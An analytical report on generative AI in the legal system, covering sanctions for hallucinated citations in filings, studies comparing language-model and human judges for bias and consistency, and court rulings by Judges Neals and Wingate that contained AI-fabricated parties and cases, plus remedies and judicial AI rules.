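Most recorded cases don't lead to a fine. Of the 50 entries from late May 2026, five carried a monetary penalty, ranging from 100 Canadian dollars to over 20,000 US dollars. For 28, Charlotin recorded a warning, an admonishment or no outcome. In several others, the court had so far only ordered the lawyer to explain.

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) puts total monetary sanctions at more than $1.15 million, based on an analysis by the company LawDistrict. It also gives 526 American cases for 2025 and 574 for the first half of 2026. If the total covers roughly these cases, the average is:

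$1,150,000 / 1,100 ≈ $1,045 per case

The expected fine is much lower, because it also depends on the chance of getting caught:

expected fine = share of false filings that courts penalise or warn about × average fine in those cases

If that share were one in ten, the expected fine would be about $105, less than many lawyers charge for the time it takes to check a brief. The actual share is unknown, and lawyers probably worry more about a disciplinary referral or public embarrassment than about the money. But fines of this size are unlikely to deter many people on their own, and they can't deter people who don't know that the tool invents things, including many self-represented litigants.

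Certification is meant to deal with that ignorance by making people confirm that they have checked. By October 2025, American judges had issued more than 100 orders on AI in filings, ranging from bans to disclosure requirements. The Fifth Circuit, Elrod's court, proposed requiring everyone who filed a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. Many of the 13 comments it received argued that existing rules already require accurate filings. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website instead.

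The critics were right that such a rule adds no new duty for lawyers. Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, for example, already treats a signature as a statement that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry into the law. The better argument for certification is that a specific question at filing may prompt someone who has never heard of Rule 11 to check the citations. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to certify and then file false citations anyway.

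Newer rules focus on the accuracy of citations rather than the use of AI. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. Texas has proposed a similar rule, and the State Bar of California wants to add the duty to verify to its rule on candour. This approach seems better because it also covers human errors, and nobody has to decide whether a spelling checker with AI features counts as generative AI.

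Individual cases offer little evidence that mild penalties change behaviour. In June 2025, eight months before the Fletcher decision, another judge sanctioned Hersh without a fine, trusting that she had learned "the importance of diligence and candor". Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case, including a family-court lawyer with four within 30 days. Liu and colleagues cite a court that chose a heavier sanction because lighter ones had failed to deter others. However, people who stopped filing false citations after a sanction don't appear in the database again, so looking at repeat offenders makes sanctions seem less effective than they are.

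American cases involving lawyers rose from 114 in October 2025 to 239 in February 2026 and roughly 420 by June. In February, Elrod wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better". The rate of new cases now appears to have stopped rising. Charlotin's database grew by about five entries a day between late April 2026, when it held 1,352, and the end of May, when it held 1,522, and it has grown at about the same pace since. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026.

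The fall could mean that sanctions and publicity are finally working. It could also mean that judges have stopped writing about an offence that no longer surprises them, or that recent decisions have yet to reach the researchers. The earlier rise is just as ambiguous. If the number of AI-drafted filings doubles while the share with a false citation falls by a third, the number of bad filings still goes up by a third:

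2 × 2/3 ≈ 1.33

Sanctions could therefore have made people more careful even while the count was rising. A better test would be to check every citation in a random sample of Florida filings from before and after the new rule, and compare the change with the change over the same period in a state without such a rule. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

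## Can an AI system decide cases as well as a judge?

It is much harder to establish whether a judge decided a case correctly than to look up whether a cited case exists, because two competent judges can read the same file, apply the same law and reach opposite results. An appeal court can overrule one of them because it has the final say, but that does not show which judge was right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose to review risk scores partly because the scores can be checked against whether a defendant later missed a hearing or reoffended, whereas the correctness of an opinion or the right amount of damages is intrinsically difficult to measure.

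Comparing risk scores with judges is also difficult, because a court can find out whether the defendants it released reoffended, but not whether those it detained would have. A systematic review of six pretrial instruments, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that their "area under the curve" ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. This means that, given a random defendant who later failed and a random one who didn't, the instruments give the first a higher score 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The evidence on whether judges predict better or worse than this is mixed.

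For other kinds of decision, researchers have to use less direct yardsticks, and a system can do well on one while failing another.

| Yardstick | What a tester checks | How a poor system could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with past rulings | Whether the system reaches the real court's result | By repeating the courts' own mistakes and prejudices |
| Correct application of a clear rule | Whether the result follows from a rule with one accepted reading | By handling textbook questions well and unsettled ones badly |
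| Consistency across like cases | Whether irrelevant changes leave the result alone | By being wrong in the same way every time |
| Quality of reasons | Whether the judgment answers the arguments and justifies the result | By writing a good justification for a result that came about some other way |

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, measured agreement with past rulings. They had language models play the judge, claimant and defendant in 100 real Chinese civil cases. Another run of a model, Kimi-K2.5, then compared each simulated judgment with the real one:

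score = 35% outcome + 25% amounts + 20% who is liable + 10% legal basis + 10% handling of several parties or claims

Simulated trials with Kimi-K2.5 as the judge scored 5.19, apparently out of 10, compared with 5.11 when the same model wrote a judgment directly from the facts. The best configuration, with a GLM model as the judge, scored 5.31. All the configurations did worst on the amounts of money. Kimi-K2.5 graded its own judgments in some of these tests, and a score of 5 doesn't mean that half the judgments were right.

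Disagreement among judges also limits how often any system can match past rulings. If ten judges would split seven to three on a case, a system that always sided with the majority would agree with a randomly assigned judge only 70% of the time. Past rulings also go out of date. Czech courts gave mothers sole custody in 86.6% of cases in 2012 and 64.5% in 2024, according to official statistics in Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), *Gender Bias in LLMs*. A system that had learned the 2012 pattern perfectly would do badly on new cases, even though it scored well on old ones.

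A better test is to give human judges and an AI system the same case file. A few researchers have managed to recruit judges for such experiments, though it is difficult. *The Judge Variable* (2025) argues that doing so has proved impractical, partly because judges tend to take offence at the suggestion that they are inconsistent.

### The Chicago experiments

Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn asked 31 American federal judges to decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. They created four versions of the case by varying whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically and whether the lower court's decision fit the precedent. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran of the University of Chicago gave the same versions to GPT-4o.

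The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the portrayal of the defendant did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment behaved like GPT-4o. To make the model more like the judges, Posner and Saran then asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and even told it to consider sympathy, according to their *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the AI assistant Claude wrote and they lightly edited. GPT-4o still dismissed sympathy as legally irrelevant.

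The human half of this comparison is weaker than it looks. Thirty-one judges make two groups of about 15 and 16 for each factor. If roughly half of them ruled each way, the gap between the groups would have to reach

1.96 × √(0.25/15 + 0.25/16) ≈ 35 percentage points

before chance became an unlikely explanation. A real precedent effect of 20 points would probably have gone unnoticed, so the experiment is poor evidence that judges ignore precedent. It also used a single case, and running the model on that case many times doesn't show how it would handle others.

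A later experiment tested whether the pattern held for a more technical question. Participants had to decide which state's law governed a claim over a car accident. The answer came from a fixed rule or a more flexible standard, depending on where the imaginary court sat. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, which reports a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, judges who had taken the test earlier gave inconsistent answers and occasionally made mistakes of fact or law, whereas the AI models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, made no mistakes.

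This is a good result on the second yardstick, but the experiment counted any departure from the law as an error, even where a flexible standard gives the judge some discretion. Federal judges also normally have clerks to research such questions and lawyers on both sides who would point out a mistake.

It is less clear from the results who judges better. Posner and Saran write that GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the judges did, but they doubt that this made it the better judge, since few people would consider the students qualified. In his lecture, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The comparison is suggestive, but students also lack experience with witnesses, procedure and difficult lawyers, which may be the real reason to keep them off the bench. Their resemblance to GPT-4o on two factors in one case doesn't show that following precedent makes them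 unfit.

A Washington Post column excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* suggests that the judges' sympathy shows either their fallibility or their superior wisdom, and that the two may be the same thing. Whether sympathy is a failing or wisdom depends on the kind of decision. A judge choosing a sentence may usually consider the defendant's character. But when an appeal is about whether the defendant's conduct was a crime at all, it is hard to see why a likeable defendant should do better than an unpleasant one.

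### Does irrelevant detail change an AI verdict?

Sympathy did not affect GPT-4o, but other irrelevant factors do. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave it six simplified Polish criminal cases and asked it to rate the likelihood that the defendant was guilty from 1 to 10. Each case had one part pointing to guilt and another pointing to innocence, and the researchers swapped their order. They ran 720 trials for each model and type of prompt.

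The order of the evidence substantially changed GPT-4o's ratings. The effect was weaker in GPT-5.2, from December 2025. In some trials the model also had to give a preliminary rating halfway through, and this changed its final rating even though the evidence was the same. Telling the models to act as legal experts, deliberate carefully or justify their answers did not reliably help.

This study has an unusually good human baseline from an earlier experiment, in which 120 people, including Polish judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, made 715 final judgments on the same cases. Like the models, they rated defendants as more likely to be guilty when the incriminating evidence came last. The comparison is imperfect because the humans read the cases in Polish and the models read a translation, but it gives no support to the idea that an AI system is free of such biases.

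In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Sierra Liu (2026) tested whether prestige and victimhood influenced five models from 2025. She ran each prompt up to ten times per model and compared the averages with published human results. In a discrimination case, the models awarded employees between 1.6 and 3 times as much when the employer was a prestigious company, while people awarded 3 times as much. An expert witness's university influenced the models less than it influenced people, and the defendant's occupation had mixed effects.

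The models rated the character of victims more highly than that of non-victims. They rated a student whose classmate broke her iPad 0.5 to 1.9 points higher, on a nine-point scale, than one whose iPad came back intact. People rated her 0.5 points higher. Unlike people, the models did not give lower ratings to a sexual assault victim who had at first consented to intimacy, though several models refused to answer some of these questions.

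Ten runs are too few for firm conclusions about individual models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest company effect, with average awards of $74.5 million and $24.3 million, but its awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. The $325 million award must have been against the prestigious company, because ten awards averaging $24.3 million add up to only $243 million. Without it, and assuming ten valid runs, the average falls to:

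(745 − 325) / 9 ≈ $46.7 million

That is 1.9 times the award against the ordinary company, a ratio typical of the other models. One run therefore accounts for all of Gemini's apparent extra bias. The spread between runs is also worrying, since a real employer would face only one of these awards.

In the Czech custody study, Harašta and colleagues described a divorce to four models and asked how the parents should divide their time with the children. In each description, one parent had one of nine problems, such as heavy drinking, debt or violence. The researchers called the parents Adam and Eve in half the runs, and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other half. The models gave 2,494 usable answers out of 2,880.

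All four models gave Eve more time than Adam when she was the one with the problem. Some of that gap might not be due to gender, because Eve had also taken parental leave and earned less. Parent2 had the same history, so subtracting the gap between the unnamed parents gives a rough estimate of the names' effect.

| Model | Eve's share minus Adam's (percentage points) | Parent2's share minus Parent1's | Added by the names |
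|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-5 nano | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Claude Haiku's result comes mostly from a few of the problems. The model gave a father who was violent towards the mother 27% of the children's time on average, and gave a mother who was violent towards the father 68%. With neutral labels in place of "father" and "mother", the shares were 29% and 30%.

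Eve's 68% may be a recording error, since it would be very odd to give a parent more time because she is violent. The models had to return a ratio, and if Claude Haiku put the other parent's share first, Eve's share was really 32%, close to the neutral result. The saved data generally leave out the models' full answers, so this would be hard to check. Harašta and colleagues also ran no significance tests and call their findings preliminary. Gender bias in custody advice is plausible, but this study doesn't establish how large it is.

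### Does the same case always get the same result?

A model can give different answers to the same legal question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) turned real cases into 500 hard questions about which party should win, and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 each one several times. All three sometimes picked different winners for the same question, even when the setting that controls randomness was zero.

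Newer models looked more consistent in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), which gave five models ten moral dilemmas, each in two wordings. Every model, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict on both wordings of at least nine dilemmas. With only ten pairs, the true rate of agreement could easily be 20 points lower, and the dilemmas were not legal cases.

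In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) ran a far larger test, using American consumers' complaints about financial companies. Two models rewrote each of 1,000 complaints in 36 styles, imitating writers of different ages, places, education levels and social classes without changing the facts. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, the model that outputs probabilities, then decided whether each complainant should receive money, some other remedy or nothing.

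Complaints written in the style of well-educated or better-off people did slightly better, but no group gained more than half a percentage point in its chance of receiving money. The systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to changes in relevant facts than to style. Individual complainants were affected more, because two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time.

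Those percentages look small partly because most complaints fail in any wording. If a system awards money in a share m of cases, and two versions disagree in a share d, then the chance that a successful complaint would have failed in another version is:

d / 2m

In one of Priest's comparisons, the systems awarded money about 9% of the time. At that rate, the chance would be between 14% and 35%. The people affected would never know that different wording might have won them the money.

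Some of the rewrites may have changed the facts by accident. Two other AI models checked a sample and flagged material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of it, but the decisions also varied among rewrites that neither model had flagged. Rewriting every complaint in one standard style before the decision removed most of the education and class gaps in GPT-4o-mini's decisions, but did not make individual decisions more stable. This suggests that a court could fix a system's group bias and still leave much of the arbitrariness.

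### How consistent are human judges?

Liu cites the usual evidence against human judges, a study of Israeli parole boards. Prisoners' chance of a favourable ruling fell from about 65% just after the board's food break to nearly zero before the next one. If hunger caused this drop, the study would badly undermine confidence in human judges.

Hunger or fatigue probably didn't cause most of the drop in favourable parole rulings before breaks. In *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions* (2011), Weinshall-Margel and Shapard pointed out that the order of cases wasn't random, and that prisoners without lawyers, who succeed less often, tended to be heard last before a break. Andreas Glöckner (2016) noted that favourable rulings take longer, so a board that avoids starting a long case just before lunch would produce much the same pattern.

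Another widely cited study found that a 10°F rise in temperature reduced favourable decisions by 6.55%. Spamann, who worked on the war crimes experiment, later reported errors in that analysis and found no reliable effect in a larger set of cases. Experiments in which a roll of rigged dice influences a sentence are harder to dismiss, but the participants sentence fictional defendants, with no lawyers arguing and no appeal.

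Stronger evidence comes from courts that assign similar cases to judges more or less at random. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and 88% with another. Differences in the merits of their cases cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. The 2.6% to 6.3% from the rewording test looks small by comparison, though asylum claims are far harder to decide than most complaints about a bank.

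One advantage of inconsistency among judges is that a biased judge affects only the cases in her own courtroom, and colleagues or an appeal court may notice that her results are unusual. If every court used the same model, its bias would affect everyone in the same direction, and there would be no independent decisions to compare its results with.

### Where AI already proposes decisions

Private arbitration has gone further than the courts. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit provider, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both parties must agree to use it. The system analyses their submissions and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final decision.

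Document-only disputes suit AI because nobody has to assess a witness, and the parties' agreement to use it removes much of the problem of consent. How much the human review adds depends on how often arbitrators change the drafts and whether those changes are right. Only the Association can report this.

Datzov (2024) writes in *AI Jurisprudence* that courts in several parts of the world have adopted automated adjudicators. But one of the most repeated examples, a "robot judge" for small claims in Estonia, never existed, and the country's justice ministry publicly denied the story in 2022. Judges in several countries have consulted AI while writing their own rulings. In *AI-Judicial Simulation*, Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026) describe a stronger version, which they call "simulated judgments", where the model helps to produce the opinion itself while the judge keeps ultimate control and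 responsibility.

### Is accuracy enough?

Some legal scholars would object to an AI system deciding cases even if it matched good judges on every measure. They argue that because a court can take away a person's money, children or liberty, it owes that person more than a correct result. It also owes her a chance to put her side to someone who can be persuaded by it, the reasons that actually led to the decision, and a decision-maker who has legal authority and must answer for the decision.

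Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI judge would be undesirable even if it accurately predicted what a good human judge would decide. Its prediction would come from correlations between features such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. A losing party who asked why she lost would get no real answer, because those patterns are not a reason to rule against her. Posner makes the related point that opinions written by models are polished and can be hard to tell from a judge's, but may not give the real basis of the decision.

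The obvious reply is that a judge's motives are hidden too, so if hidden motives disqualify AI, they should also count against human judges. Posner himself describes a gap between how judges justify their decisions and how they reach them. The war crimes experiment is an example, because a judge is unlikely to admit in an opinion to having found the defendant likeable.

This reply weakens the argument about reasons but barely affects the one about authority. Litigants can appeal against a judge's stated reasons, newspapers can criticise her, and in many places a government or electorate chose her. Posner thinks this matters most when the arguments on each side are evenly balanced: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". An appeal court could check the stated reasons in an AI judgment just as well, but there would be no judge to hold responsible for the original decision.

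The other reply to this argument is that many people don't get the hearing it depends on. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat describes waiting months for a trial over a traffic ticket and says he would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot" instead. He proposes that courts try using AI in minor cases if all parties consent.

An AI tribunal that makes more mistakes than judges could still help more people with good claims if more of them can use it. Suppose 100 people have good small claims, but 40 give up because a lawyer costs too much or a hearing takes too long. If judges decide 90% of the remaining 60 claims correctly, 54 people get what they are owed. An AI tribunal that was right only 80% of the time, but was fast and cheap enough for all 100 to use, would help 80. But it would also attract people with bad claims and wrongly grant one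 in five of those claims, at the expense of defendants who might otherwise never have faced one.

The case for AI is therefore strongest where little is at stake, the alternative is no decision, and either side can still take the matter to a human judge. Lat's condition of consent also matters, but it is easier to meet for a driver contesting a ticket than for a customer whose contract already binds her to the company's choice of arbitration.

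## What happens when a judge relies on AI for a ruling?

Unlike parties to an AI-assisted arbitration, who have agreed to it, the parties to two American federal lawsuits in 2025 didn't know that court staff were using AI until false statements turned up in the judges' rulings. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges to explain. Their replies are the main public account of how an AI system's errors ended up in court orders.

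### An intern's research in New Jersey

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals issued an opinion refusing to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in the drug company CorMedix. On 22 July, a defence lawyer sent him a list of errors in the opinion, which Grassley (2025) later repeated in his letter to the judge. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that nobody had accused them of making, including that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". It also attributed quotations to court decisions that didn't contain them, and said that other judges had refused to dismiss cases they had in fact dismissed.

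These errors concerned the substance of the dispute. The lawsuit was about misleading investors, so an invented company statement was close to invented evidence. The reversed outcomes also made the precedents look more favourable to the investors than they were.

Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone, against the rules of both the school and his chambers (a judge's office and staff). Draft opinions there normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software. This opinion was an early draft that reached the docket, the court's official case file, without that review. Neals withdrew it the day after the lawyer's letter, and on 19 August he issued a new opinion with the same result.

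Grassley complained that the new opinion didn't mention the old one. He seems to have been wrong, because Neals quoted a footnote in which the court acknowledged that it had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". But the quoted footnote doesn't mention AI or identify what was false.

Neals wrote that the withdrawal had swiftly avoided any irreparable harm. By then the opinion had been public for about three weeks, and the defence lawyer said it had already served as precedent in other lawsuits, according to The Washington Times (2025).

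Neals had told his staff about the AI ban only verbally, and he has now put it in writing. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors think courts have more to gain from embracing the technology. The intern had already ignored one ban, so making sure every draft goes through review would probably help more than a clearer ban.

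### A clerk's draft in Mississippi

On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order against a Mississippi law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. Such an order blocks a law for a short time until the court can consider the matter properly. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case, quoted four phrases that weren't in the law, and cited declarations by four people who don't appear in the record. It also claimed, without evidence, that three institutions had already cancelled programmes because of the law.

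Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity to draw together public information from the docket. As in New Jersey, an early draft had supposedly reached the docket without the usual review. Parts of the two judges' letters are almost identical, including the phrase "a draft that should have never been docketed". The judges probably worked from a common text, so their letters aren't fully independent accounts.

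The state's lawyers reported the errors two days after the order. Wingate then replaced it with a corrected version that bore the original date, and removed the first one from public view. Mississippi Today reported that the state asked him to restore it, arguing that the appeal court would need a complete record. He refused, calling the errors "clerical" and saying that no further explanation was needed (ABA Journal, *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*). He acknowledged the use of AI only in October, in reply to Grassley.

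The corrected order was also wrong. It cited a 1974 appeal court case, Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk, that Mississippi Today couldn't find when it looked in July 2025. In August, Wingate incorporated the corrected order into a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while the lawsuit continues. Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the region, as writing that the problem came to light at the court's own hearing. The hearing was on 31 August 2026, 13 months after the newspaper raised the question.

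In his October letter, Wingate blamed the posting of the wrong draft and didn't mention Cousins. But if posting the wrong draft had been the only failure, the replacement should have contained no invented cases. Either nobody checked its citations or the check failed.

The judge now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and staff must attach a Westlaw printout of every cited case. The printout requirement should catch an invented case, since there would be nothing to print. An invented witness could still go unnoticed unless the second clerk also compares the draft with the case file.

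### Why the appeal court removed the judge

On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit cancelled the injunction and sent the case to a different judge. The appeal judges had raised reassignment themselves in August, when they asked lawyers to be ready to discuss it at the hearing, according to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*.

American appeal courts rarely take a case away from a judge. The Fifth Circuit considered whether Wingate would struggle to set aside his earlier views, whether keeping him would damage public confidence, and whether the benefits of a new judge outweighed the burden of repeating work. On the first point, Judge Jerry Smith noted that Wingate had removed the false facts without explaining why the order should still stand. Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) reproduces this reasoning.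 Smith thought an embarrassed judge might also be tempted to prove he had been right.

One of the three appeal judges, Catharina Haynes, joined only the paragraph giving the result, so the harsh criticism comes from the other two. The court imposed no sanction.

It is hard to say how much the AI errors mattered to the outcome. The majority also thought that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, which could have been enough to overturn the injunction even if every citation had been real. *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* (Brewer, 2026) reports that one judge at the hearing asked whether the court could be confident that the invented citations hadn't swayed the decision. That is the right question, but an appeal court has little evidence beyond the text of the order, which nobody could trust in this case.

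The mistakes hurt both sides. Wingate's orders kept Mississippi from enforcing parts of its law for about 15 months, and the state had to argue about which version of an order belonged on the record. The teachers, parents and students who challenged the law hadn't invented anything, but they lost their injunction and must now persuade a new judge. Boston 25 News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* reports that the challengers had several weeks to ask the Fifth Circuit to reconsider before the law could take effect.

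### Rulings in other courts

An Oklahoma state judge admitted to an investigator from the state's bureau of investigation that he had used ChatGPT for research on an order that cited two nonexistent cases, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). His case shows that the problem isn't confined to interns and clerks.

In 2023, a federal judge in the Brazilian state of Acre issued a ruling that cited invented precedents from one of the country's highest courts, and the losing party's lawyer noticed. The judge attributed the error to overwork and an assistant's use of ChatGPT. The National Council of Justice, which oversees Brazilian judges, opened an inquiry.

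In October 2025 an appeal court in Esquel, Argentina, annulled a robbery conviction because the trial judge had left in his ruling a chatbot's message saying that a section was ready to copy and paste. The appeal judges objected that nobody could tell how much of the reasoning was the judge's own, and they did not need to find a false citation to annul the conviction. They ordered a new trial before a different judge.

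Indian courts have disagreed about how much a fabricated citation matters. In 2025 a civil judge in Vijayawada relied on four invented precedents in a property dispute. The High Court of Andhra Pradesh accepted that they were fake but upheld the order because it thought the judge had applied the right principles. In early 2026 the Supreme Court of India was stricter, treating a decision based on fake judgments as potential misconduct and not just a legal error.

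The High Court's approach spares the winning party a second hearing over a mistake that didn't affect the result. The Argentine approach protects the requirement that a judge actually weigh the case, which can't be checked from the result alone. Starting again seems easier to justify in a criminal trial, where the defendant may go to prison.

### When a court signs a lawyer's fabrications

A judge can also publish AI errors without anyone in chambers using AI. American judges often ask the winning side to draft the order and then sign it, sometimes with changes. If the draft contains citations fabricated by AI and the judge doesn't check them, those citations become part of the court's decision.

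A judge appears to have relied on AI in the case of Hannah Payne, who was appealing a murder conviction in Georgia. Chief Justice Nels Peterson said at a hearing in March 2026 that the order denying her a new trial cited at least five cases that didn't exist. At least five more citations didn't support the point they were cited for. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026) links to both the order and the prosecution's draft. The prosecutor replied that the order she submitted had since been revised, but Peterson pointed out that her earlier brief also cited the nonexistent cases.

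In June 2025, in Shahid v. Esaam, the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a judge's order in a divorce case because it relied on two fictitious cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, and the judge had approved it. The wife had to appeal to get it overturned. The court fined the lawyer $2,500 and sent the case back.

Courts also make citation errors without AI. In 2024, after dropping its proposed certification rule, the Fifth Circuit posted a reminder that cited a rule about bankruptcy appeals where it apparently meant one about disciplining lawyers. National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* found the mistake still online more than two years later and repeated in others' commentary. It was probably a typing error and didn't decide anyone's case, but its repetition shows how readily lawyers copy a court's citation without checking it.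 Nobody seems to have measured how often such errors appear in rulings, whether written with or without AI.

### What can the affected party do?

The easiest remedy is to ask the judge for a correction. Neals and Wingate both withdrew their rulings within a day of hearing about the errors. This works best when the error is easy to prove, such as naming a party who was never in the case. An objection to a subtle misreading of a real precedent looks like ordinary disagreement with the judge.

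The deadline for using this route can be short. The federal court in New Jersey normally allows 14 days to ask a judge to reconsider an order, and the CorMedix lawyer wrote after 22 days. Neals acted anyway, but a less cooperative judge might have refused. A correction may also leave the outcome unchanged, as it did for CorMedix.

A party can appeal a ruling to other judges, but in the federal courts it usually has to wait until the whole case is over. CorMedix ordinarily could not have appealed the refusal to dismiss right away. Mississippi could appeal because the rule has an exception for preliminary injunctions, though generally not for temporary restraining orders.

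Appeal judges mainly review whether the result is right, not how the opinion was written. They can uphold a ruling for reasons the first judge never gave, and American law requires them to disregard errors that don't affect the parties' substantial rights. A fabricated case in a ruling therefore helps the losing side on appeal only if the ruling can't be justified without it.

Cost is another obstacle. If an appeal costs $15,000 in legal fees, someone who has lost a $10,000 claim would lose money even if they won the appeal, unless the other side had to pay those fees. Mississippi had an attorney general's office to pursue the errors, but self-represented litigants may not even have the database access needed to discover that the judge's precedents don't exist.

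A party can demand reasons. US federal rules require them for an injunction, although judges can decide many other motions without detailed findings. European human rights law generally requires courts to give adequate reasons. But a party can't tell from the reasons alone whether a person or an AI system wrote them.

The party would have to ask for disclosure to find out whether AI was involved, and in the United States there is no general right to it. Judges' deliberations with their staff are normally confidential, and the federal Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover the courts. Ben Cooper, a law professor at the University of Mississippi, told Mississippi Today that it might be virtually impossible to know whether Wingate's staff had used AI. An inquiry by Grassley, a Senate committee chairman, settled the question, but few litigants can get such an inquiry.

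Some judges voluntarily disclose that they used AI. In 2025 Christopher McNall, a British tax tribunal judge, said in a decision that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise documents but had made the decision himself. The parties then knew where to look for mistakes and could compare the decision with the documents.

Suing an American judge over a ruling almost always fails, because judicial immunity protects judges from paying damages for their judicial acts, even careless or malicious ones. In Stump v. Sparkman (1978), the Supreme Court protected a judge who had approved the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl without a hearing. The rule prevents people who lose a case from suing every judge who rules against them, but it also means that someone harmed by an AI error can't claim damages from anyone in chambers.

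Anyone can file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge, but the law excludes complaints that directly concern the merits of a decision. A successful complaint also doesn't change the ruling. A complaint could still be useful when a judge hides the use of AI or repeatedly fails to check its output.

### Secret scores and open questions

State v. Loomis (2016) is the best-known American ruling on how much a defendant may learn about software used in sentencing. Wisconsin had charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A report for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that rated him at high risk of reoffending. The judge referred to the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison.

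Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the company kept its method of weighing the factors secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records that went into the scores, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, that the judge must give independent reasons, and that the report must warn about the tool's weaknesses, including the secrecy.

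Access to the inputs helps, since a wrong entry about past arrests could raise a score. But Loomis couldn't test whether the tool gave too much weight to a correct answer. Warning judges about the secrecy alerts them to this problem but doesn't give anyone the means to solve it.

The ruling is even less help to someone whose judge has used ChatGPT. Loomis knew about the scores because they were in his report. A party who doesn't know the court used a chatbot can't inspect what a clerk typed into it, and asking the same question again may produce a different answer.

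In January 2023, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, ruled that a health insurer must cover an autistic child's treatment without charging certain fees. He put four legal questions to ChatGPT and printed the answers in his judgment. In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court held that he had not violated the right to a fair process, because he had reached and justified his decision before consulting the chatbot.

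The court could examine ChatGPT's role because the judge had published the exchange. It couldn't observe his reasoning directly, so it had to treat the order in which he wrote and the strength of his other reasons as evidence that he had decided for himself. A judge who wanted to hide AI's influence could write the ruling in the same order.

The court said that judges must be transparent about using AI, take responsibility for checking it, protect private data and never let it replace their own reasoning. It also ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines, which the council did in December 2024. Colombian parties therefore have a principle to rely on when they demand disclosure, while Loomis contains no equivalent for language models.

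### Rules for judges and their staff

| Rules | Main requirements | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| US interim guidance, July 2025 | Verify all AI output, don't delegate decisions, consider disclosure | No dedicated enforcer; each judge runs chambers |
| England and Wales guidance, updated October 2025 | Check output, protect confidential information, take personal responsibility | No dedicated enforcer; appeals and judicial discipline in serious cases |
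| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | Risk controls, logs, human oversight and information for affected people | National authorities, without interfering in judicial decisions |

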